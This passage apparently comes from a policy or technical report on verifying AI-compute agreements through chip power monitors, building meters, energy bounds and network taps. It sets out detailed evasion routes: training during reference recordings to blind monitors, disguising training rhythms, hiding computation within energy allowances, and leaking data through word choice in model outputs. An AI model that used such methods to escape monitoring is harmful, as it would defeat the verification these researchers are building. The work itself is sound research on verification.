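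An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary scientific-style calculations, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, because nobody had declared them. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't establish a violation. The method would work well for a data centre that serves one model all day. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would have to declare and record far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer list.

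### When the reference recording is wrong

The operator controls the chip while the inspectors make the reference recording, so the recording is an obvious target for tampering. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a bad reference triggers alarms during permitted work, from silent ones, in which the monitor raises no alarm even during training.

If the reference leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises obvious false alarms. When Kimpson gave it a reference that contained only decode, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle, which inspectors would quickly notice and fix. But the monitor failed silently when he added idle recordings to the part of the reference that sets the threshold and not to the part that trains the detector. The detector gave these recordings high scores because they were unlike its training data, and the high scores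 raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

An operator could produce the same effect deliberately by training a model during the recording session. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, or 90 seconds in roughly half an hour, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden of Kimpson's test runs. When training made up 7% of the recordings the detector learned from, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary training of a whole model.

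The inspectors can check for this by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged all of it, while the one blinded by idle recordings flagged 0.17%. But when training made up 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training and missed the hidden run, so a test using only undisguised training would have given false reassurance. The inspectors therefore need test cases that are about as hard to detect as what a cheat would do. To design them, they must again imagine how someone might hide training, which is part of the problem the reference method was supposed to avoid.

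Kimpson mainly recommends that inspectors witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train. He compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors check each warhead against a template and the hard part is proving that the template is real. Baker and colleagues suggested making the recordings on the verifier's own chips, which would keep the operator out of the process. But the verifier would then again depend on the maker for chips, and the recordings would have to transfer from one chip to another. Kimpson's results with borrowed classifiers suggest they may not transfer well.

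Even a recording made honestly has to cover more than one day. Short references that Kimpson took from a single decode run wrongly flagged 29% of decode on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. His main reference, drawn from several sessions, wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day.

### False alarms across a hundred thousand chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, or about 0.114 an hour. If that rate carried over, the ten thousand chips in our example, monitored separately, would produce about 1,140 false alarms an hour, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate. A hundred thousand chips would produce about 11,400 an hour, or three every second.

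The true false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single alarm occurred during that time. The monitor raised no alarms in less than half an hour of declared inference, which is compatible with any rate up to about 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. A classifier that Kimpson fitted to the same chip for comparison raised three alarms in the same half hour, which is also a rate of 6.3 an hour.

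A longer test would narrow the range. To show with 95% confidence that a chip raises no more than one false alarm a year, the verifier would need about 26,000 chip-hours without an alarm, which a thousand chips could supply in just over a day. But even at that rate, 100,000 chips would raise 11 false alarms an hour.

It may be better for the verifier to consider alarms across all the chips together. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for less than 0.1% of the idle time. If false alarms on different chips are independent, fewer than 100 out of 100,000 chips should be in alarm at any moment. A large training run would set off thousands at once. The verifier could therefore ignore scattered alarms and send inspectors only when, for example, a thousand chips are in alarm at the same time. This would miss small training runs, but the agreement in our example is about large ones.

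The weak point is the assumption that the monitors raise false alarms independently. If the operator introduced a new kind of inference or updated its software on every server, all the monitors might raise false alarms at once. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, because the published experiments each used one chip.

### One meter for many chips

The other way to reduce the number of alarms is to use fewer sensors. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia chips and a 150-megawatt supply. Its power passes through 60 main switchboards, three in each of 20 halls. A verifier could put a meter on each switchboard, and each meter would cover about 1,400 chips.

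Kimpson and colleagues worked out how to detect training from such a meter's readings. This is difficult because the rhythm of a real run drifts. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the entire run for minutes or hours. A simple test for a strong oscillation at one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly.

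Their method borrows from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where a faint tone also wanders in pitch. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points where its frequency stands out from the others in the frame and loses a point for every step that it moves up or down:

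*V* = (total contrast along the path − total number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A drifting rhythm still scores well because the path can follow it. Random fluctuations score poorly because their strongest frequency jumps around from frame to frame and the penalties cancel the gains. The method flags training if *V* exceeds a threshold. In the simulation, this tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

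The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A reading averaged over a full second would cover an entire cycle of high and low power and hide the variation. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, so ordinary billing data would be too coarse.

A switchboard meter with a 1% chance of a false alarm every five minutes would produce 0.12 false alarms an hour, almost the same rate as Kimpson's chip monitor. Switchboard metering would produce fewer false alarms overall because it needs fewer sensors. Sixty meters would produce about seven an hour, compared with about 9,400 from a probe on each of the 83,000 chips.

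Since a large training run lasts for weeks, the verifier can also combine evidence from many windows before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues convert each window's score into a number that is large if permitted work would rarely score so high, then multiply these numbers together. They raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows with scores above anything in the 5,000 training-free comparisons are enough, so the verifier would catch a blatant run in ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this procedure produced three false alarms. At the same rate in the real world, sixty meters would produce a false alarm about once every eleven days.

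### The cost of hiding from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid most windows. The more effective of the two forms tested hid 73% of five-minute windows.

Training is harder to hide for a whole run than for a single five-minute window. Among runs that used the more effective form, the verifier caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day by combining evidence across windows. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. The other form hid 55% of windows, but within six hours the verifier had caught every run that used it.

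Neither form of disguise slowed the chips down, but both made the model learn less from each calculation. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on one A100 and found that, to reach the same quality, the more effective form needed 93% more computation and the other needed 267% more. A sensible operator would choose the first form, which is harder to detect and needs less extra computation, so the range of 93–267% overstates the computation needed to hide training. When they tuned the training settings separately for undisguised training and for this form, the extra computation came to 81%. At that rate, an operator disguising training on 10,000 chips would get the results of about 5,500 chips training without disguise.

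A state that badly wants the model may accept that much extra computation. It is unknown whether a large model would need the same increase, since 30 million parameters is hundreds of times smaller than the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's study. The percentages also can't be compared directly with Gargiulo and Kulp's 28–69%, which are losses of speed. A 50% loss of speed is equivalent to 100% more computation.

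### Innocent work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in the power, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads other than training, including a scientific program with a similar cycle and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. They also gave the verifier three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, and each labelled every one of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. A faster meter would not solve this, because no meter can distinguish two jobs that use power in exactly the same way. Compliant operators might cause false alarms by, for example, processing large batches of documents overnight.

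The chips' own power management can also produce a rhythm. In the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, this rhythm had a frequency of about 0.3 to 0.45 Hz and appeared whenever the load varied. In a cluster, the rhythms of separate chips should partly cancel out. At a switchboard feeding 1,400 chips, a shared training rhythm would be 1,400 times as large as on one chip, but independent power-management rhythms would combine to only about 37 times as large (the square root of 1,400). The verifier could also list each building's known rhythms and ignore them, although an operator that knew the list could shift its training to one of those frequencies.

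The method needs no keys, sample chips or design documents from the chip maker, so it depends on the maker less than a classifier for single chips does. But the maker still decides how the chip manages its power, and an update could add or weaken a rhythm in the power draw even if the meter's readings stay accurate. Nvidia engineers took part in the work of Choukse and colleagues, which evaluated firmware that keeps a chip's power above a set minimum to protect the grid.

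### How closely the simulation matches real data centres

All the results for building meters come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation follows a model that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They assumed that training alternates between computation and communication in cycles, at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, with computation taking 55–80% of each cycle and power falling by about 30% during communication. They based these figures on published measurements, but data from the newest data centres were not public. Kimpson and colleagues had to write the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real readings. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference part, so it is less certain than the detection rate.

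Measurements from real clusters suggest that the simulation makes training look harder to detect in one way and easier in another. Choukse and colleagues found that power fell almost to the idle level during communication, and *EasyRider* gives a drop of 80–95%, both much larger than the simulated 30%. A deeper swing should be easier to detect. But *EasyRider* says the swings happen every few seconds, and Choukse and colleagues report intervals as long as tens of seconds, depending on job size. The tracker searches only for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long, so it could miss some of the largest runs, which are the ones the agreement is meant to prevent, even if the operator did not try to hide them. Kimpson and colleagues say the verifier can extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer frames, but they did not test how well this works.

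The tracker also assumes that the chips train in step, so it isn't designed for methods that let some chips run ahead of others. Choukse and colleagues say such methods can make the resulting model less accurate. An operator could also install batteries between the meter and the chips to smooth the swings. The verifier would then need a meter on the other side of the batteries. Kimpson and colleagues plan to put an external meter on a real training run that uses many chips, but they do not yet have the equipment.

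## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

A monitor that detects training doesn't measure the size of the training run, which many proposed rules depend on. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order, which the White House rescinded in 2025, that required reports on any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The agreement in our example bans training only above a certain size, so to enforce it the verifier would like to know how many operations the chips carried out. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems like a natural way to estimate that number.

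### Adding up the declared work

Baker and colleagues call the general approach compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computation a data centre did in, say, a month, adds up the declared work that it has checked, and compares the two. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total, too little computation is left over for a large hidden run.

A verifier can look for hidden computation by counting chip-hours. It records how long the chips were active and compares that with how long the declared work should have taken. But chips may run at under 1% to about 90% of their top speed, depending on the job and the software. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% and the operator has secretly improved its software to reach 50%. The declared work then takes only four-fifths of the hours the verifier allows, and the operator can use the remaining fifth for something else. If the verifier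 instead assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, a fifth of the operator's hours look suspicious.

The verifier could also convert power readings into a number of operations, which avoids guessing how efficiently the software runs. However, an honest operator's chips may do more operations than it declares, because engineers often make chips recalculate intermediate results during training when storing them would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the verifier accepts recalculation as an explanation for any excess, a dishonest operator can use it to explain away hidden computation. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the amount of recalculation. A complete ban would make training much less efficient, but inference doesn't normally involve recalculation,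 so a cap would have little effect on the operator in our example.

A harder problem is that the same power reading may fit several jobs. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. For a given reading, the first could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that the first server did 100 of A and the second did 100 of B. In fact, it ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 of each, so it hid half of its work. The verifier could block this trick by refusing to accept such an inefficient division of work, but the operator has many other ways to change how much computation it gets from a given amount of energy.

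### Why one reading fits many workloads

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple description of a chip's power draw at time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) + *P*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)

*P* is the power in watts, *F* is operations per second, and *r* is the energy each operation takes. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead, meaning the power the chip would draw anyway for things like leakage and cooling. The meter measures only *P*. Suppose it reads 300 watts and the overhead is 100 watts. The other 200 watts could power 200 trillion operations per second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 100 trillion at 2 picojoules each.

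The operator has a lot of control over *r*. The main influence is the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the most energy-intensive format used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least intensive. The data matter too, because a circuit uses energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. Multiplying zeros by zeros flips almost no bits, while a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns flips every bit of the input each time. The choice of data changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88.

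Fetching data from more distant memory added only 4%, but this test used large matrix multiplications, which do a lot of arithmetic for each number they fetch. Generating text for customers involves much more memory traffic, so the uncertainty could be greater in a data centre that does inference. The supply voltage also affects the energy a computation uses, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that factor at about 1.5. They based this estimate on general knowledge of chips because their computing service didn't let them set the clock speed, which determines the voltage.

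### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The total energy used over a monitoring period is the sum of the energy used by the declared work, any hidden work and overhead. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but not exactly how much energy each one took. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total up to the highest that the declared work could have produced.

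A cheat can exploit this allowance by running the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeping the overhead low and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. Dividing the saved energy by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the largest number of operations that it could hide. Kimpson and colleagues express this number as a fraction of what the chip could do in the whole period:

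energy limit = *h* × (*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) ÷ *r*<sub>cov</sub> + Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*r*<sub>cov</sub> × *C*<sub>max</sub>)

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = *γ* × (1 − *h*)

The bound, *β*, is the smaller of the two limits. The last column of the table gives values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
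|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>max</sub> | Operations the chip could do in the period at top speed, in the declared number format | 1 unit |
| *h* | Declared operations as a fraction of *C*<sub>max</sub> | 0.5 |
| *r*<sub>hi</sub>, *r*<sub>lo</sub> | Highest and lowest energy that a declared operation could take | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| *r*<sub>cov</sub> | Lowest energy that a hidden operation could take | 0.8 |
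| Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> | Highest possible overhead energy minus the lowest | Makes the second term of the energy limit 0.05 |
| *γ* | Top speed in the hidden work's number format divided by top speed in the declared format | 2 |

The energy limit is 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) ÷ 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. So *β* is 0.30, and the operator could hide at most 30% of what the chip could do at top speed in the declared format.

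The operator can also choose *h*. Declaring more work gives the operator a larger energy allowance but leaves less time for hidden work, so its best choice is the *h* at which the two limits are equal. In the example, that is 0.78, which raises *β* to 0.44, and the verifier should plan for this higher value.

The formula assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. An operator that declared work it never did could use the entire energy allowance for that work on other computation. The verifier therefore needs a separate check on the declaration, such as re-running samples of the declared work.

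### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured matrix multiplications on A100s to get real values for the formula. Declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. An idle chip drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. They put the uncertainty in the overhead at 41.2 watts, including meter error.

To measure how much energy hidden work would use, they ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in a ten-second window, added increasing numbers of multiplications of zeros, and recorded how much the energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the energy per operation, because the chip draws some power whether or not it does the extra work. The lowest result was 0.51 picojoules per operation, for 8-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's published top speeds, an A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast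 as 16-bit ones, so *γ* is 2.

With these values, the worst case is a *β* of 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The operator could then hide more operations than the chip could do in the whole period at 16 bits, but only because the hidden work uses the faster 8-bit format. When Kimpson and colleagues used speeds they measured instead of Nvidia's figures, the bound fell to 0.91. It was 0.66 if the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, which they consider highly likely for training an advanced model.

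The bound assumes that the operator can minimize the energy used by declared work, the overhead and the energy used by hidden work all at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried to hide work on a real chip. In the honest version, the chip did a set amount of declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then sat idle until the ten seconds were up. In the cheating version, it did the same declared operations on data that took less energy, then filled the remaining time with hidden 8-bit work until the total energy matched. The meter test accepted any total up to three standard deviations above the honest average. The largest hidden load to pass was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when declared work took up 21.6%. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared work, so the chip achieved more than half of the theoretical maximum.

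An operator would find it harder to cheat this way while serving real customers. In the A100 tests, processing random numbers, which stood in for ordinary data, took about as much power as processing the most power-hungry patterns. To keep the power use of its declared work low, an operator would probably have to fill that work with artificial data such as zeros, and a verifier that looked at the data would notice.

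### What it takes to lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column gives the shortest time in which ten thousand A100s, each with its own meter, could hide 10<sup>25</sup> operations under the bound.

| Condition | What it demands | *β* | Time to hide 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
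|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier knows the declared number format | The operator declares the format, and the verifier confirms that the work ran in it | 1.16 | 1 month |
| The verifier knows the clock speed and where in memory the data are | Signed readings from the chip, clocks that the site locks at one speed, or possibly an antenna near the rack | Not calculated | – |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work | The verifier has similar chips, and the operator supplies the actual code and data for secure checking | 0.34 | 3.6 months |
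| Hidden work costs as much as real model layers | An assumption about what the operator would hide, which the meter can't confirm | 0.071 | 17 months |
| The chip is never cold | The chip is busy throughout the period, with its data loaded | 0.059 | 21 months |

At a hidden fraction of 0.059, ten thousand chips could hide about as much work as 590 chips running at top speed. That would be a tolerable gap for an agreement about large training runs, but most of the improvement depends on conditions that the verifier can't yet meet or check.

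The clock speed is the first obstacle. A chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower, and each operation then takes less energy. If the verifier re-runs the declared work without knowing the operator's clock speed, it may measure the wrong energy use, and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of the three ways to learn the clock speed is ready for use. Signed clock readings would also make the verifier rely on the chip maker for truthful evidence, which an external meter is supposed to avoid. An antenna would avoid this reliance, but nobody has shown that it would work for this purpose.

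The 0.34 bound also depends on how closely the verifier's chips match the operator's. Measurements on A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues allowed for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. A verifier that distrusts Nvidia might prefer to re-run the work on another company's chips, but Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the difference could then be 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the bound to about 0.54. So a verifier would get a tighter bound by using chips from the same maker as the operator's, even though the meter doesn't depend on the maker.

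The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. Multiplying zeros achieves nothing, so Kimpson and colleagues measured two arrangements of a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, running on real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the energy of multiplying zeros. The 0.41 from the real cheating test is therefore less alarming, because the hidden work in that test used only 0.54 picojoules per operation. At 2.53 picojoules, the same energy would have supported useful work equal to about 9% of the chip's capacity. But two versions of one layer are a narrow basis for a security guarantee, and someone hiding work might find useful operations that need less energy.

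In the last row, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. A trusted reading of the overhead at the site would reduce the bound to 0.030.

All of these figures could be too low for a real inspection. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the A100's own counter, which is the kind of on-chip reporting that an external meter would replace, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it. An external meter would have its own error and would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion. The range of energy use is probably also too narrow, because the clock speed barely changed during the tests.

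They also don't have a version of the bound for a whole data centre. The operator can decide how to spread declared work across the chips, which makes readings from a single shared meter harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that separate meters would give smaller errors, but measuring each chip precisely might require redesigning the servers and installing thousands of devices. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and for backup generators without meters.

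### Why the same meter can still detect training

A power meter can't rule out a hidden load larger than the chip's normal capacity, even though the tracker described earlier detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulation. The results differ because the two methods use different information from the same readings.

Suppose two chips each average 500 watts for five minutes. One draws a steady 500 watts, and the other alternates between 650 and 350 watts about once a second. Both use 150 kilojoules, so a test based on total energy can't distinguish them, but a tracker that detects rhythm easily can. However, if two training runs have the same rhythm and one gets twice as many operations from each joule, the rhythm doesn't show which run is larger.

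The tracker in the building-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues subtracts the average power before it looks for a rhythm, and its score would stay the same if every reading doubled. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with a probe that can't measure a steady current. The energy bound instead uses the sum of all the readings, which would stay the same if they were shuffled, even though shuffling would destroy the rhythm.

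The operator also has to cheat differently against each method. It can exploit the energy bound by changing how much energy an operation uses, for example with another number format, but this doesn't remove the rhythm of training. To hide the rhythm, it has to vary its training schedule, and the best such disguise in the simulations needed 81–93% more computation. A verifier that used both methods would force the operator to do both at once, and nobody has tested how much it could hide that way. The cheating run on the A100 had to match only the total energy, so a monitor that followed the power over time might have flagged it.

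Detection alone would be enough for an agreement that banned all training in a data centre. It is less useful if the operator is allowed to train small models, because the tracker would also pick up the permitted runs. The verifier would need to know a run's size to tell whether it was over the limit, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that total energy only weakly constrains that size. Tracking the rhythm also doesn't help with undeclared work that has none, such as secret inference.

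Baker and colleagues' third method of compute accounting may be a better way to estimate the amount of hidden computation. The verifier puts a sensor on each chip and counts the chip-hours in which the readings match the declared work. Any hidden work must fit into the remaining hours, unless the operator has disguised it. For example, if the readings from 100 of the ten thousand A100s failed to match for 30 days, those chips could have done at most about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations at 16 bits, less than 1% of a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. This calculation uses the chips' top speed and needs no estimate of energy per operation. But Baker and colleagues point out that an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while producing the same readings, then use the spare time for something else.

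## Recording network traffic with taps

A network tap records the data that the chips send and receive, which gives the verifier much more direct evidence of their work than a power reading does. However, the operator wants to keep these data secret, and some links carry far too much data to record.

### Traffic across the boundary and traffic inside

Engineers call the traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and the traffic among its own machines "east-west". In our example, the north-south traffic consists of customers' requests, the model's answers and the commands that the operator's staff send to the machines. The volume is small. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 256 Nvidia H100s or H200s serving a language model produce about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Even if each token travels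 separately with about 250 bytes of packaging, the total is only 0.77 gigabits a second. Ten thousand chips would produce about 30 gigabits a second, which fits on one ordinary data-centre link. This is a minimum, because the operator may also have other north-south traffic, such as file transfers.

There are two main kinds of east-west traffic. Chips exchange data with the storage system when they load a model, read a dataset or save a checkpoint, which is a copy of a partly trained model. An operator that had declared only inference would struggle to explain regular checkpoints. Chips also exchange intermediate results with each other when they share a job. In training, these include gradients, which the chips combine at every step to correct the model's weights. Ordinary inference produces no gradients, so they are direct evidence of training. But taps may have to record a great deal of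 this traffic, because the links leading out of a 256-chip unit can carry up to 204.8 terabits a second, about 270,000 times the unit's estimated traffic with the outside world.

Cankaya points out that a perfect tap at the data centre's boundary would in theory be enough, because the operator has to send instructions in and get results out. Taps inside it are a backup in case the boundary tap misses some of that communication.

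### A fingerprint for the verifier

The verifier can keep a hash of the traffic while the operator keeps the data, so the verifier doesn't have to read the traffic as it passes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the verifier holds the string for "hello" and later asks what the message was, the operator can't pass off another message, because its hash wouldn't match. Cryptographers call this a commitment because the operator can no longer change the data, even though it hasn't yet disclosed them.

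In practice, one hash would cover many packets, the small parcels in which networks send data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If the first customer's answer is 120 tokens long and the second's is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator sends both requests and both answers to a trusted cluster, which re-runs the work and checks whether the resulting packets give the same hash. The inspectors learn only whether the hashes match.

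The number of packets per hash is a compromise between easy checking and secrecy. Checking a single hash of a month's traffic would mean repeating a month's work. But if each token had its own hash, the verifier could identify every token, because a language model has only about 200,000 possible tokens and their hashes could all be computed in advance. *Fingerprinting* calculates that a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try every plausible sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or a hundred packets in each hash, would make such guessing impractical.

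The operator also has to store everything it might later need to disclose. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, ten thousand chips would produce about 126 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €2.25 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and compression would reduce the cost of storage.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour a similar division of labour, with narrow-purpose devices in the data centres and confidential checks at a separate site that both sides verify. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre AI verifiable this way.

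### One packet through the gateway

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four co-authors designed the Secure Gateway Device for the boundary. Suppose a chip in our data centre sends part of an answer to a customer. The packet contains the text and a header with the addresses and other delivery details.

Encryption protects the packet on the internet, but many data centres leave their internal traffic unencrypted. A server near the edge encrypts outgoing packets and decrypts incoming ones. The gateway sits just inside that server, so it handles the packet in readable form. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted packet, and the operator saves the keys so that the trusted cluster can decrypt it later.

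The packet then reaches a component called an active warden, which cleans the header. Some header fields can take almost any value, and software in the data centre could hide a message in the choice. The warden overwrites these fields. It can fill unused space with zeros, but some values have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them could hijack the connection. Whoever chose the random values could use them to send messages, so the operator and the verifier generate them together:

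1. The operator's device picks a number, say 0110, and the verifier's picks another, say 1011.
2. Each device sends the other a commitment to its number, so neither can change its choice.
3. Both reveal their numbers and combine them, writing a 1 wherever the digits differ. The result is 1101.

As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't control the result. The devices prepare these values in bulk, so the packet doesn't have to wait for them. The warden keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds packets back briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.

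Next, a processor that the verifier trusts hashes the packet's contents together with those of neighbouring packets. It leaves out the headers because operators rarely store them. The packet continues to the customer, and the hash goes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

The verifier's processor has just handled confidential text and could leak it, so the fibre to the verifier passes through a passive splitter, a piece of glass with no transistors or firmware that diverts part of the light into a second fibre. This gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own records and confirms that nothing else was sent. A component that lets light through in only one direction prevents the operator from using this connection to interfere with the verifier's copy. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, so that the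 processor can't signal through small delays. The verifier has its own splitter to check that the operator didn't alter the hashes.

Splitters around the warden let both parties check that it used the agreed random values, so each party has to trust only its own processors and the physics of light in glass. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, an earlier account of the design, Cankaya explains that this matters because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying, and failing, to build electronics that both sides could trust. A factory can plant a backdoor by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into a chip's silicon, which inspectors would have great difficulty finding even with an electron microscope.

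Like any tap, the gateway doesn't rely on what the AI chip reports about itself. Boundary traffic follows public standards, so the verifier needs little design information from the chip's maker. However, the verifier needs its own processors from a supplier it trusts.

The gateway is still only a design. The paper describes a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/800 of the traffic from our ten thousand chips, and reports no hardware prototype or full-scale test. Purpose-built hardware should be much faster, since other researchers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of fast taps to timestamp trades. The combination is untested, particularly against an operator trying to defeat it.

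### Hidden work behind the boundary

A boundary tap limits the export of results but does not stop hidden work. Customers' requests can contain almost anything, so an operator could disguise its instructions as an ordinary request. The warden can't freely rewrite requests without risking damage to the service. The chips could then carry out the hidden work without sending anything across the boundary until the operator wanted the results.

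The model's answers are the largest remaining channel for secretly sending data out. Models generate words partly at random, so an operator could hide information in the choice of words. Re-running the work removes most of this freedom, but chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the check has to allow small deviations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. If our ten thousand chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could export 2 megabits a second, and exporting a one-terabyte model would take 46 days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer.

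An operator might not need to export a secretly trained model, though, because it could keep the model in the building and export only the answers. Cankaya allows 16 to 32 bits for an efficiently encoded token, so 2 megabits a second could carry about 60,000 to 125,000 tokens a second. That is a lot of text, even though it is at most about 0.6% of what the data centre produces.

Cankaya elsewhere suggests that strict rules on outgoing traffic could reduce the hidden flow to about 100 bits a second for a data centre with 100,000 chips, but calls this an informed guess, made without data on the traffic of real AI data centres. The figure presumably assumes that the verifier can reproduce the answers exactly. At 0.1 bits per token, the same data centre could leak 20 megabits a second, or 200,000 times as much.

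### Sampling the traffic inside

Taps inside the data centre can record the hidden work itself, because a large training run has to use the network links to pool its gradients. But a tap on a server's connections may have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues conclude that such taps would need to sample the traffic, process it on the spot, or both.

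Cankaya's scheme puts a passive splitter on every fibre that leaves a 256-chip unit, which is 256 fibres in the configuration he describes. An optical switch connects one fibre at a time to a recorder, chosen at random so the operator can't predict which will be recorded next. The recorder captures about 0.01% of the traffic, or 20 gigabits a second. If a hidden training run produced 1% of the traffic, 500 independent samples would have a 99% chance of including some of that run's traffic.

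A sample is useful only if the verifier can tell where it came from. A single block of intermediate results can be distinctive enough to identify the calculation behind it, and some blocks reflect tens of thousands of tokens of text. Cankaya proposes that the operator label each block with the job and step that produced it, so that a trusted cluster can repeat the step and compare the results. Operators can't store all of this traffic, so the taps would probably have to keep the sampled blocks, not only their hashes. The wider problem is to show from such samples that a cluster ran only its declared code, which Baker and colleagues regard as unsolved.

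The table gives Cankaya's estimates of the cost of taps at each level of the network.

| Location | What a tap records | Coverage | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Requests, answers and staff commands | All traffic, as hashes | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models and datasets loaded, checkpoints saved | Probably all traffic, as hashes | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |
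| Copper links within a rack | Intermediate results that stay in the rack | None without new hardware | No estimate |

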